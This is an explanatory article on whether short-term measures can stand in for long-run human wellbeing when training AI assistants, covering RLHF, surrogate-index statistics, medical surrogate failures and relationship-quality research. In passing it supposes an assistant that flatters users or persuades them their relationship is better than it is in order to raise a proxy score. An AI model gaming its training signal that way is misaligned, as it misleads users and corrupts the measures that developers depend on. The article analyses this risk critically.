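# Short-term proxies for long-run human wellbeing in AI training

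## Why long-run wellbeing cannot be used directly as a training signal

AI developers train assistants largely on judgments that people make within minutes of reading an answer, but the answer's effects on someone's life may take years to show. Long-run wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes over years or decades, can therefore only be measured too late to train on. Researchers have proposed using proxies instead, which developers can measure within minutes to months.

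Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she should confront her partner about money he seems to be hiding. The assistant replies that her suspicion is reasonable and that she deserves honesty, and it drafts a message for her to send that evening. She finds the reply clear and kind, gives it a thumbs-up within a minute, and sends the message. The couple may have the conversation they needed, part over something innocent, or stay together and trust each other less. The developer will have used her rating to train the model long before anyone can tell which of these happened.

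*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. It describes a cluster of about 50 instances in which users had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached. Many of these users regretted it at once ("it wasn't me"). Such cases were very rare, but the analysis covered single conversations, so it could only find regret that came soon enough for the user to return to the same chat and say so.

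### From a preference to a trained assistant

The standard way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The model then produced different answers to the same prompt, and the contractors marked which they preferred. The team used these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer and gives the prediction as a score. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the first model so that its answers scored higher.

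In the usual formulation the reward model gives each answer a number r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A leads by two points, raters should pick it about 88% of the time. Training sets the scores so that these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

Whatever the rater could not judge at the time of the comparison is missing from r, and no later step adds it. For the final step, Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored the replies. If raters prefer a reply that takes the woman's side to one that asks what else might explain the money, the first kind of reply gets the higher score, and the assistant will tend to give it to everyone who brings a similar question. The contractors were also mostly judging answers to other people's prompts, so they did not have to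 confront a partner or live with the result. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than with "human values" in some broader sense. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier application of the method to text, contains a similar warning that a model may fit human ratings well and still miss what people care about, because the ratings may miss it.

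Sharma and colleagues point out that training now often includes synthetic data that developers generate from written principles, though human feedback remains central. Written principles can greatly reduce the influence of raters' tastes, but they help less with timing, because a person or a model still has to judge an answer before its consequences occur.

It is harder to say how much the timing matters in practice. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ended, and again when the software detected a related later event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Eight participants used it for two weeks and produced 182 conversations, 71 of them with a follow-up. Ratings of trust changed between the two moments (p = 0.045), mostly downward, and participants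 attributed the changes more to what they had since checked or reconsidered than to the passing of time. The study is too small and short to establish much, but the participants' explanation is plausible, and it would apply more strongly to a decision about a marriage than to one about a hotel.

Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate. They used a classifier to flag conversations with "disempowerment potential", their term for a risk that an exchange distorts the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. But the thumbs-up rate was well below average when the transcript showed that a user had already acted on the assistant's words in a way that went against their own values, often with signs of regret. So ratings can reflect harm that happens before the user gives the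 rating. As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

Asking the woman in five years how things turned out, and training on her answer, would take too long for a product that developers replace every few months. It would also be hard to work out which earlier actions caused the outcome, a problem known as credit assignment. By then she will have changed jobs, taken advice from friends and had many other conversations with the assistant. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the time horizon grows, and that training then drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful.

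### What the target would be

Even a developer who could wait for long-run outcomes would have to decide what to measure. Philosophers have long disagreed about what wellbeing is, and *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) sorts their theories into four families. Hedonic theories identify wellbeing with pleasure and the absence of suffering. Conative theories identify it with the satisfaction of desires, including those a person would have if better informed. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Perfectionist theories identify wellbeing with virtue and the exercise of characteristic human capacities, such as courage and practical wisdom.

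The theories differ if the story changes. Suppose the woman never raises the matter, her partner is deceiving her, and she lives contentedly with him for thirty years. A hedonist would find little to object to. On a conative theory, her life went worse than she believed, because she wanted an honest partner and did not have one. An objective list theorist would probably also rate the relationship lower, though for a different reason, and a perfectionist may care most about whether she had the courage to ask. Even with a complete record of her life, a researcher would not know how to score it without choosing between these theories.

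Cases like this are designed to make the theories disagree, but the theories agree about most of life. Close and supportive relationships are pleasant, most people want them, they appear on nearly every list of objective goods, and people exercise many of their virtues in them. Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest that the elements of wellbeing support one another, as when virtues help someone reach meaningful goals and the goals bring satisfaction and happiness. A developer can therefore start from these shared elements before philosophers settle which theory is right. But a single training score also needs a weight for each element, and the theories' agreement doesn't supply the weights. Someone who must choose between a relationship and a career can agree that both are part of a good life and still not know which to choose, and Laukkonen and colleagues note that such trade-offs vary with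 culture and stage of life.

### The Lehman and Ngo proposal and what followed

*We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo published in The Gradient in August 2024, starts from this overlap among theories. Nobody can define wellbeing conclusively, but they think this is acceptable because people agree on many things that make a life go well, such as having a loving partner or close friends, doing work that feels worthwhile, getting better at things, and often feeling good.

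Their proposal comes in a passage on RLHF. Wellbeing over years or decades is what matters, they write, but "we cannot wait decades to gather human feedback for a model". They ask for research in three directions instead:

- **Proxies.** Training should draw on "validated short-term proxies for long-term wellbeing". Their examples are the quality of intimate relationships and time spent in flow, which is full absorption in an activity whose challenge matches one's skill.
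- **Existing longitudinal data.** Models should learn from records that follow lives over time, where such records exist. They mention web journals, autobiographies and scientific studies.
- **Expert judgment.** Developers should collect the judgment of people who devote their lives to helping others flourish, such as counsellors and therapists.

Longitudinal records, experienced therapists and short-term proxies all avoid the wait for long-run outcomes, but each has limits. Longitudinal records cover lives that have already unfolded, but few of those lives included an AI assistant, and people who write autobiographies are unrepresentative and write with hindsight. An experienced therapist has seen the results of many decisions, though mostly among people who sought help, and often only until treatment ended. Only proxies yield new measurements from an assistant's own users. These measurements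 are useful only if they predict how people's lives go later, and the essay offers no evidence that relationship quality or flow would do so. The proposal takes up one sentence of a long essay and depends almost entirely on the proxies being validated. Lehman and Ngo also write that they do not want measures to become direct optimisation targets, which is in tension with the plan to build proxies into training, and the issue remains in dispute.

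In May 2026, Laukkonen and colleagues, whose affiliations include Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, called for short-term metrics that can predict long-term flourishing, arguing that longitudinal data are hard to collect at scale. This was part of a broader research programme, "positive alignment", that treats human flourishing as a technical goal alongside the prevention of harm. They cite earlier work by Lehman but propose new measures. One is immediate change in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three needs that self-determination theory treats as the basis of wellbeing. Others are whether a user moves from impulsive to reflective desires, and whether the assistant helps someone finish a task while building the skill to do it alone next time. These are more closely tied to a single conversation than relationship quality is, so a developer could measure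 them sooner, but that doesn't establish that they predict long-term flourishing.

Anderson and colleagues cite *Positive Alignment* but not Lehman, and seem to have reached a similar position largely by a different route. They argue that providers should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that the provider optimises and evaluates for long-term wellbeing. Their version is closer to an engineering plan. Users who agree would answer follow-up questions days or weeks later, and developers would use the answers for evaluation at first, and as training signals only where validated. For broader studies, they suggest existing questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. The outcomes they target, such as reduced regret and progress toward goals, can show within weeks, so the plan is practical partly because it doesn't cover the full decades that Lehman and Ngo were worried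 about.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper from Google Research and Google DeepMind, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment myopia" for a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. They weigh the near-term value of AI against its possible long-term costs to cognitive capacity, social health, affective wellbeing, and identity and agency. Under social health, for instance, they weigh advice and companionship against weaker interpersonal skills and less tolerance for friction with other people. Much of their evidence for the costs is early or speculative, and they say that training methods are not the only cause. More useful here is their explanation of why the research has changed so little. Studies that follow users over time usually report after a model is finished, and they rarely influence the objectives or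 data used to train the next one. Denton and colleagues call for new infrastructure to convert such findings into training objectives, but do not provide it.

### Engagement, retention and approval

Developers already have many quick measures that could in principle stand in for wellbeing. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in minutes, messages or clicks. Retention is whether they come back, and approval is whether they say they like an answer. A defender of using these measures can argue that adults who freely choose to keep using something presumably benefit from it. Economists call this way of interpreting choices revealed preference.

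Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, criticised that reasoning a year and a half before the essay with Ngo. He argued that people's choices are a decent guide to their needs until somebody designs products to influence those choices. To illustrate this, he built a small simulation in which an agent moves about a grid looking for squares that satisfy its needs, from shelter up to self-actualisation. Each square has a salience, which is how strongly it attracts the agent, and a rate at which it fills the need. In the supportive version, more salient squares fill needs faster. In the adversarial version, Lehman added highly salient squares that fill the need for belonging slowly. The agent heads for the most salient square it remembers and stays until the need is full, so slower squares hold it for longer and get more engagement. The result follows from the rules Lehman chose and is no evidence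 about how people behave, but it does show that higher engagement need not mean greater benefit, even when nobody makes an obviously foolish choice.

The history of recommender systems, the software that picks what people see on video and social media sites, suggests that a longer horizon would not fix this. Denton and colleagues describe how platforms that had optimised for clicks and likes recognised that these diverged from users' longer-term interests and moved to "long-term value", which in practice they mostly defined as long-term retention. Retention covered months instead of seconds, but it still measured use of the platform rather than users' wellbeing.

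Approval is a better candidate because it at least relies on the person's own judgment. It may be all a developer needs for tasks like summarising a document or fixing a program, and Anderson and colleagues would keep it for these because the user can judge success immediately. It also protects users from a developer who thinks he knows better. But approval records only what the user thinks of an answer when rating it. Even conative theories, which take people's wants most seriously, usually give special weight to what people want when they are informed, and the woman with the suspicious bank statement was not yet informed when she clicked.

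A wellbeing proxy has to measure how the person's life is going. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her write messages to her partner during a quarrel. If the quarrel drags on and she returns every night for another message, engagement and retention both rise, and her approval may stay high as long as each reply takes her side. If she were asked three months later how things are with her partner, she might say they are bad, even though engagement, retention and approval were all high.

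## What it takes for a short-term measure to be validated

Asking the woman after three months how things are with her partner is better than counting her messages, but a developer would still need evidence that her answer is a valid proxy for her long-term wellbeing. Lehman and Ngo's essay in The Gradient uses "validated" in two ways. It describes both psychological surveys that measure autonomy, which developers could adapt for the users of an AI app, and short-term proxies for long-term wellbeing. A survey can measure autonomy very well without predicting how the user will be doing in ten years.

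### Four claims in one word

Researchers who call a measure validated may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The most modest requirement is that the instrument measures what it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. To test a questionnaire on autonomy, they might check that scores stay stable when nothing in a person's life has changed, that they agree with other measures of autonomy, and that they don't simply track cheerfulness. Ngo's *AI Wellbeing Dashboard* proposes items for people to answer after using an assistant, such as "This interaction made me feel more able to make my own choices". Even if an item like this comes from an established questionnaire, someone has to test it again in the new setting, since a user might agree with it only because the assistant had just praised him for thinking independently.

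A measure has predictive validity if it forecasts a later outcome when nobody intervenes. The evidence comes from studies that measure people once and follow up years later. A measure can have predictive validity without construct validity. For example, a questionnaire meant to measure autonomy that mostly picks up cheerfulness could still forecast wellbeing well.

A stronger claim is that raising the thing a measure tracks raises the later outcome. Following people over time is not enough to show this. Researchers have to change that thing, ideally at random, and see whether the later outcome changes.

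The last claim is surrogacy, which means that an intervention's effect on the measure reveals its effect on the outcome. Developers need this because they will see how a new model changes the proxy and have to infer how it changes people's lives. Surrogacy differs from causation, since a proxy may raise wellbeing while an intervention that raises the proxy does more harm in some other way. Conversely, *Doubly-robust evaluation of high-dimensional surrogate markers* (2020) points out that a variable can be a good surrogate even if the treatment does not work through it. Suppose a programme improves people's friendships, which leads both to more shared meals and to greater wellbeing. The number of shared meals may then track the programme's benefits even if eating together does nothing by itself. But an app that reminded people to eat together would raise the number without improving their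 wellbeing. Because surrogacy depends on the intervention as well as the measure, nobody can establish it for a measure once and for all.

### From prediction to training

The tempting inference is that some measure P predicts wellbeing, so training an AI to raise P will raise wellbeing. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. People with higher P now tend to have higher wellbeing years later.
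2. This is at least partly because what P measures raises wellbeing.
3. Training will lead the assistant to raise what P measures, and not only the score.
4. A rise that the assistant causes has the same later effect as the differences that already exist between people.
5. The assistant does not lower wellbeing in other ways by as much as it raises it through P.

Predictive validity supports the first premise and none of the others.

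A short-term measure can predict later wellbeing without affecting it, because of confounding, where something else influences both. An easygoing person may quarrel less with her partner and also take disappointments lightly, so her relationship score and her later wellbeing would both be high even if the relationship contributed nothing. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but there is some evidence that this often isn't enough. For *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities spent a day pooling what they knew about predicting long-run effects from short experiments. They expected confounding whenever a platform learns the link between early and late behaviour only from observing its users, since people who are active this week are also active months later partly because they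 have more free time. They cite a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, the music service, that let researchers compare observational estimates with the true long-term effect. The observational estimates were often biased, even with extensive controls, and sometimes had the wrong sign.

Reverse causation is possible even though wellbeing in 2036 cannot affect a questionnaire filled in today, because wellbeing persists and people's current wellbeing can affect their answers. A person who is already doing well may judge her partner more kindly and become absorbed in her work more easily, while depression can have the opposite effect. If a study does not record how people were doing at the start, its estimate of P's effect on later wellbeing will partly reflect the effect of earlier wellbeing on P.

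The remaining premises concern the assistant, so no study of people living without one can settle them. An assistant might persuade the woman that her relationship is better than it is, which would raise the score without improving the relationship. This risk grows once a developer trains the assistant to raise the score. The assistant might also bring about a real improvement that doesn't last. Couples who differ in closeness usually differ in years of shared history, and closeness that comes from a well-drafted apology may not last as long. Or the relationship might improve while she sleeps less and sees less of her friends.

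### The Prentice criterion

Medical researchers met this problem long before AI developers did. A cancer drug may take years to show whether it extends life, while a tumour may shrink within months. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice gave an influential definition of a surrogate, which *Informed decision-making*, a review of the methods, quotes. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice this requires the surrogate to predict the outcome and to capture all of the outcome's dependence on the treatment. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate, Y the later outcome and X the person's characteristics beforehand, the main condition is

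Y ⊥ W | S, X,

which means that once we know S and X, learning W tells us nothing more about Y. Take two groups of people who were alike at the start, only one of which used the assistant. Among those with the same P after three months, users and non-users should go on to have the same wellbeing on average, and the same spread around it.

Side effects break this condition, and so does confounding between the proxy and the outcome. Suppose P has no effect on later wellbeing, a sunny temperament raises both, and the assistant lifts everyone's P by one point. A user who scores 7 would have scored 6 without the assistant, so a non-user who scores 7 probably has a sunnier temperament and will tend to do better later. Randomising who gets the assistant doesn't remove the problem, because temperament still affects both P and later wellbeing.

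Data can also satisfy Prentice's conditions without a causal link between the effects on the surrogate and the outcome, as *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes. In the temperament example, a helpful side effect of the assistant could raise users' later wellbeing just enough to close the gap with non-users. The condition would then hold by accident and might fail for the next model.

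Statisticians also consider the criterion very demanding. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "probably unrealistic", and the *SPIRIT-Surrogate* guidance on trial protocols describes it as conceptually important but of limited practical use. The guidance also describes a later approach, principal stratification, which compares what would happen to the same people with and without the treatment. It requires, among other things, that the treatment affect the outcome only in people whose surrogate it also affects. For an assistant, this would mean that using it could not make anyone better or worse off in the long run unless it also changed their P.

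To check the Prentice criterion directly, a researcher must observe the treatment, surrogate and long-run outcome in the same people. This requires running the long trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace, so the result can only save time when testing later treatments.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, start from the data that researchers more often have. One sample comes from a recent experiment, which records who received the treatment and what happened to several short-term proxies. The other comes from a long-run study, which records the same proxies and the eventual outcome but not the treatment. Their method uses the long-run study to estimate

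h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average later outcome among people with proxy values s and starting characteristics x. This function is the surrogate index. The researcher then calculates h for everyone in the experiment and compares the averages. If the experiment assigned the treatment at random,

estimated long-run effect = mean of h among the treated − mean of h among the untreated.

When the relationship is linear, this reduces to multiplying the treatment's effect on each proxy by that proxy's coefficient in the long-run data and adding up the results. The advantage over picking a promising measure is that the data determine each proxy's weight.

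The estimate equals the true long-run effect under three assumptions. First, the treatment must be unconfounded, meaning that, among people with the same starting characteristics, those who got it would otherwise have fared the same as those who didn't. Random assignment ensures this. Second, the proxies together must satisfy Prentice's surrogacy condition, so that none of the treatment's long-run effect bypasses them. Third, the two samples must be comparable, so that people with the same proxies and starting characteristics have the same distribution of later outcomes in both. Athey and colleagues remark that earlier work on surrogates relied on comparability implicitly.

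The three assumptions together provably have no testable implications in the two samples, so no one can detect a failure from the data the method uses, however badly the assumptions fail. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for cases with unmeasured confounding.

### Job training in Riverside

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a case where the answer was known, using data from Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers had assigned people to the programme at random and followed them for nine years, or 36 quarters. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme group and 1,040 in the control group. The programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years.

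Athey and colleagues set aside the long-run Riverside results and tried to predict them, using employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the early quarters as proxies. They estimated the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them had been in the programme. For comparison, they calculated a "naive" estimate, which assumes that the average effect on employment so far will last.

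| Quarters of data used | Surrogate index (points) | Naive estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 24 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The naive estimate was almost double the true effect, because the programme's effect started large and then faded. The index was similarly close for earnings, estimating $239 a quarter against a true $249.

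This is an impressive result, but the conditions were favourable. The proxies were mostly early measurements of the outcome itself, and the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average. A relationship questionnaire is less directly related to how someone's life goes. The choice of six quarters also depended on hindsight. An analyst who stopped after one quarter would have estimated 1.1 points, which was far too low, and the small standard error would not have revealed the problem.

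Because they had the full data, Athey and colleagues could test assumptions that are normally untestable. After six quarters, the proxies seemed to capture nearly all of the programme's effect, and the researchers could not distinguish the remaining 0.4 points from zero. The comparability assumption failed, because people in Riverside had long-run employment about one point lower than people elsewhere with the same proxies and background, a statistically clear difference. The estimate held up despite this, but it depended heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

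*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another success, with customer revenue over 18 months as the outcome. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual long-term revenue. A policy optimised directly on early revenue did not detectably beat the status quo, so the index seems to have added something that the raw short-term figures lacked. Here too, the long-term outcome was more of what the proxies already measured.

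### How sound parts can give the wrong sign

Now suppose a developer runs a randomised trial of a chatbot and finds that it raises P by 0.3 standard deviations (SD). Long-run data show that each SD of P adds 0.2 SD of wellbeing, and for once the link is entirely causal. The surrogate index gives

0.3 × 0.2 = +0.06 SD.

But users also spend evenings with the chatbot that they would have spent with friends, and over the years this costs them 0.10 SD of wellbeing. The true effect is

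0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04 SD.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome itself worse. Here, P measures what it is supposed to measure, it both predicts and causes wellbeing, and the trial was randomised. The paradox arises only because part of the chatbot's effect on wellbeing does not go through P.

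A larger trial would only narrow the margin of error around +0.06. Sigerson and colleagues warn that surrogate indices often produce much narrower confidence intervals than the long-run outcome would. These intervals account for sampling error but not for the chance that the assumptions behind the index are false.

Measuring more helps if the developer knows what to measure. Suppose the trial had also recorded time with friends and found that it fell by 0.5 SD, and that each SD of it adds 0.2 SD of wellbeing. The index would then subtract 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and give the correct answer, −0.04. Athey and colleagues recommend using several proxies for this reason. In their example, an advertiser learns from informative adverts that clicks predict sales, then tries clickbait, which brings clicks without interest. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website removes much of the error.

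A developer who can't list every path may still be able to argue that the bypassing effect is small. Athey and colleagues give a formula for the range of true effects consistent with a given limit on the bypassing effect. If the chatbot's effect outside P is at most 0.10 SD in either direction, the true effect lies roughly between −0.04 and +0.16. That range includes both negative and positive effects, so it doesn't settle whether to release the chatbot. Another common summary, the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains, isn't useful here. It equals one minus the ratio of the effect outside the surrogate to the total effect, which in this case is 1 − (−0.10 / −0.04), or −150%.

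The paradox can also arise without a side effect, when people differ both in how P affects their wellbeing and in how the chatbot affects P. Suppose that P has no effect on wellbeing for half the users, while each SD of P adds 0.4 SD of wellbeing for the other half, so the average is still 0.2. Now suppose the chatbot raises P by 0.8 SD in the first half and lowers it by 0.2 SD in the second. The average effect on P is still +0.3, so an index that ignores the two groups still gives +0.06. The true average effect is half of −0.2 × 0.4, which is −0.04 again. If the long-run study recorded which group people belonged to, the index could use a separate slope for each group and get the sign right. This is one reason to include x in h(s, x), though researchers have to know which characteristics to record.

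### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

The best-known surrogate failure in medicine had much larger effects. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and leave it prone to extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is often fatal. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore looked likely to save lives.

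The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with three such drugs. Its best-known results are for two of them, encainide and flecainide. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the evidence, the trial compared these two with placebo in 1,498 people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and still had at least six extra beats an hour. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study*, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early. Patients on these drugs had 3.6 times the risk of dying from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

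Confounding may explain part of the failure. Extra beats may have been largely a sign of a badly damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would do little good. But that would not explain the excess deaths, which suggest that the drugs also did harm that counting extra beats could not detect.

Evidence for or against a surrogate comes from particular treatments and patients, so CAST does not show that surrogates generally fail. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that the enrolled patients were at unusually high risk, and that doctors went on to apply the result to heart conditions the trial never studied.

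CAST was also easier to run than an equivalent trial of an assistant would be. Deaths were frequent and easy to count, so ten months and 1,498 patients were enough. A developer would need about 9,800 people in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a 0.04 SD loss in wellbeing, and would have to follow them all for as long as the harm takes to appear.

### Testing a surrogate across many experiments

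A series of trials might come closer than a single trial to establishing surrogacy in general. For each past trial, researchers can calculate the effects on the proxy and on the true outcome, then check how well the first predicts the second. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) extends this approach to the surrogate index, so that researchers can test a set of proxies as one score. Comparing effects across trials gives the most direct evidence for surrogacy because it tests the inference a developer wants to make.

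Online platforms have far more data for such tests than medicine does, and their experience is fairly encouraging. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop mostly agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. They cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision to launch a feature would have been the same at two weeks as at two months 95% of the time. They add that even a biased index can support good decisions if it usually gets the sign of the effect right.

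Most of this evidence concerns business measures, such as visits and viewing time, over weeks or months. The exceptions are more relevant to wellbeing, because several involve the quality of what people were shown. Facebook weakened its ranking's quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than the rest, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent people only the more relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first, but a year later they spent more time there than the control group. In both cases, anyone choosing by the first month's results would have picked the worse product.

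Testing across experiments can also make a proxy look valid by chance. If the treated group in a small trial happens to contain more cheerful people than the control group, the treatment will seem to have raised both the proxy and wellbeing. Over many small trials, such accidents produce a convincing correlation between the two effects, even if none of the treatments did anything. To check for this, Sigerson and colleagues describe shuffling the treatment labels at random and seeing whether the correlation remains. One remedy is to split each trial in two, taking the effect on the proxy from one part and the effect on the outcome from the other, so that the same accident can't influence both. Researchers also need at least as many long-run trials as the index has proxies, and few organisations have enough. The trials they do have are unrepresentative, because teams tend to stop the obviously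 harmful ones early.

Almost no evidence of this kind exists for AI assistants. *Toward an Empirical Science of AI Character*, a forum post arguing for more research on wellbeing, says its author knows of no public work that tracks whether deployed models support their users' flourishing over time.

### Which assumption an AI system strains most

Unconfounded treatment is the easiest of the surrogate index's three assumptions to satisfy, because a developer can choose at random who gets a new model. People in the control group may use a rival product instead, but this mostly changes what the trial compares.

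Comparability is more doubtful. Studies long enough to show how people's lives turned out must have recruited them well before AI assistants were common. When those people said they felt understood, they meant by other people. If someone today gives the same answer with a chatbot partly in mind, the old data may not predict her future well.

The weakest assumption, though, is probably that nothing bypasses the proxies. This is partly because, in the bias formulas that Athey and colleagues derive, errors in comparability matter less when the treatment has little effect on the proxies. In the chatbot example, if an SD of P now added only 0.1 SD of wellbeing instead of 0.2, the index would be wrong by 0.03. This error alone could turn a benefit into a harm only if higher P now went with lower wellbeing. A bypassing effect does not shrink in this way, and nearly all of the 0.10 loss enters the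 error however little the chatbot changes P. A new version of an assistant will probably change most people's relationships or working lives only slightly, so the larger part of its effect could easily lie outside the proxies.

Assistants can also affect long-run wellbeing in unusually many ways that a proxy doesn't measure. The GAIN programme aimed to get people into work, and its proxies covered work, pay and welfare, whereas the same assistant may draft a person's messages, do part of her job, teach her children and keep her company. Denton and colleagues list possible long-term harms in areas ranging from cognitive capacity to identity, and a short questionnaire is unlikely to cover them all.

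Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change to a service keeps affecting people after the experiment ends, which violates the classical surrogacy assumption. Suppose someone loses a skill in her second year with an assistant because she no longer practises it. A proxy from her third month could reflect that loss only if her early use already made it predictable. By the second year, the developer may also have replaced the model. The workshop's experts generally agreed that an index works only among experiments of the same kind, and that one built from older experiments can go out of date as the experiments change.

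The assumption is easier to defend when a developer is comparing two similar versions of an assistant than when asking whether the assistant benefits people. Suppose one version raises P by 0.3 SD and the other by 0.2, and both also lower users' wellbeing by 0.10 SD because users spend less time with friends. The index gives +0.06 and +0.04, while the true effects are −0.04 and −0.06. The developer would correctly choose the first version over the second, although users would have been better off with neither. If the first version raised P more by keeping people in conversation longer, even the choice between the two could be wrong.

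## Relationship quality as a proxy

Lehman and Ngo's first example of a short-term proxy was the quality of intimate relationships. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in marriages and other romantic couples. More broadly, relationship quality means how satisfying, supportive and free of hostility a person's close relationships with other people are, including those with friends, parents and children. Evidence about marriages may not apply to all of these relationships.

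### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers usually measure relationship quality by asking people about it. In *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (2020), Joel, Eastwick and colleagues define relationship quality as a person's perception of whether their relationship is good or bad. They use satisfaction as the main indicator because they have never come across a dataset on couples that lacked it.

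One standard questionnaire is the four-item version of the Couples Satisfaction Index, which Janette Funk and Ronald Rogge published in 2007. Its items include "In general, how satisfied are you with your relationship?" and "I have a warm and comfortable relationship with my partner". Scores range from 0 to 21, and a score below 13.5 suggests marked dissatisfaction. It takes about a minute to complete, so a developer could give it to users every few months.

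A score like this differs from whether someone has a partner or how many people they see in a week, which are easier to count. People can have poor relationships with their partners, and in Joel and colleagues' data, whether couples lived together, were married or had children generally mattered little to how good they thought the relationship was. Someone can also see many people and confide in none of them. Loneliness is closer to relationship quality, but it concerns the gap between the relationships people have and the ones they want, so a person with a good marriage can still be lonely for friends. *Toward a Science of Relationship Forecasting* (Gordon, Thorson and colleagues, 2025) summarises the field's view that close relationships matter to health and wellbeing through their quality as well as their presence.

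The four items also omit hostility and fear, which are part of the wider definition, and a person who has come to expect little may report that she is satisfied.

### Satisfaction at 50 and health at 80

The best-known evidence comes from the Harvard Study of Adult Development, which began following Harvard students in 1938. According to Harvard Gazette's *Things money can't buy* (2025), the study's director, the psychiatrist Robert Waldinger, says its main lesson is that strong relationships make people happier and healthier. In a TED talk transcribed by Amara, he said that the men who were most satisfied with their relationships at 50 were the healthiest at 80, and that cholesterol at 50 did not predict how the men would age. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, he called satisfaction with relationships, particularly marriages, the best predictor of a happy and healthy life.

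The claim seems to go back to Waldinger's predecessor, George Vaillant. A review of Vaillant's book in *The Christian Century* mentions his assertion that a good marriage at 50 is a better predictor of ageing well than low cholesterol. The closest published analysis is Vaillant and Kenneth Mukamal's June 2001 paper in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, which *Science News* covered at the time in "Healthy aging may depend on past habits".

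Vaillant and Mukamal studied 237 of the Harvard men and 332 men who had grown up in poor parts of Boston. They recorded what the men were like before age 50 and how they were doing at 75 to 80, or at 65 to 70 in the Boston group. They classed about a quarter of each group as "happy-well", meaning free of disability and doing well socially and psychologically.

The paper's predictor was a stable marriage, which is different from satisfaction with relationships. A man counted as having one if he had reached 50 without divorce, separation or serious marital problems. It was one of six factors, and the other five were not smoking heavily, not abusing alcohol, exercising, keeping a normal weight and coping maturely with stress (also listed in Harvard Magazine's *The Talent for Aging Well*). Among the Harvard men still in good health at 50, 25 of the 44 with all six factors were happy-well at 80,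 compared with none of the 66 with fewer than four. A stable marriage still predicted ageing well after the researchers adjusted for the other factors, but they thought smoking and alcohol were arguably the most important.

One reason to discount the result further is that the outcome partly contains the predictor. To decide who was happy-well, the researchers used ratings of mental health that included the quality of the man's marriage between 50 and 65, and his satisfaction with his marriage over the previous twenty years. For the Harvard men, they also counted closeness to his wife. A good marriage at 49 therefore predicted, in part, a good marriage later.

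The other reason is confounding. Vaillant and Mukamal found that earlier smoking and alcohol abuse explained most of the strong association between the men's social support and their physical health. Heavy drinking, for example, may both cause liver disease and harm a man's marriage. The paper suggests that good social support in old age may largely result from the habits that keep people healthy.

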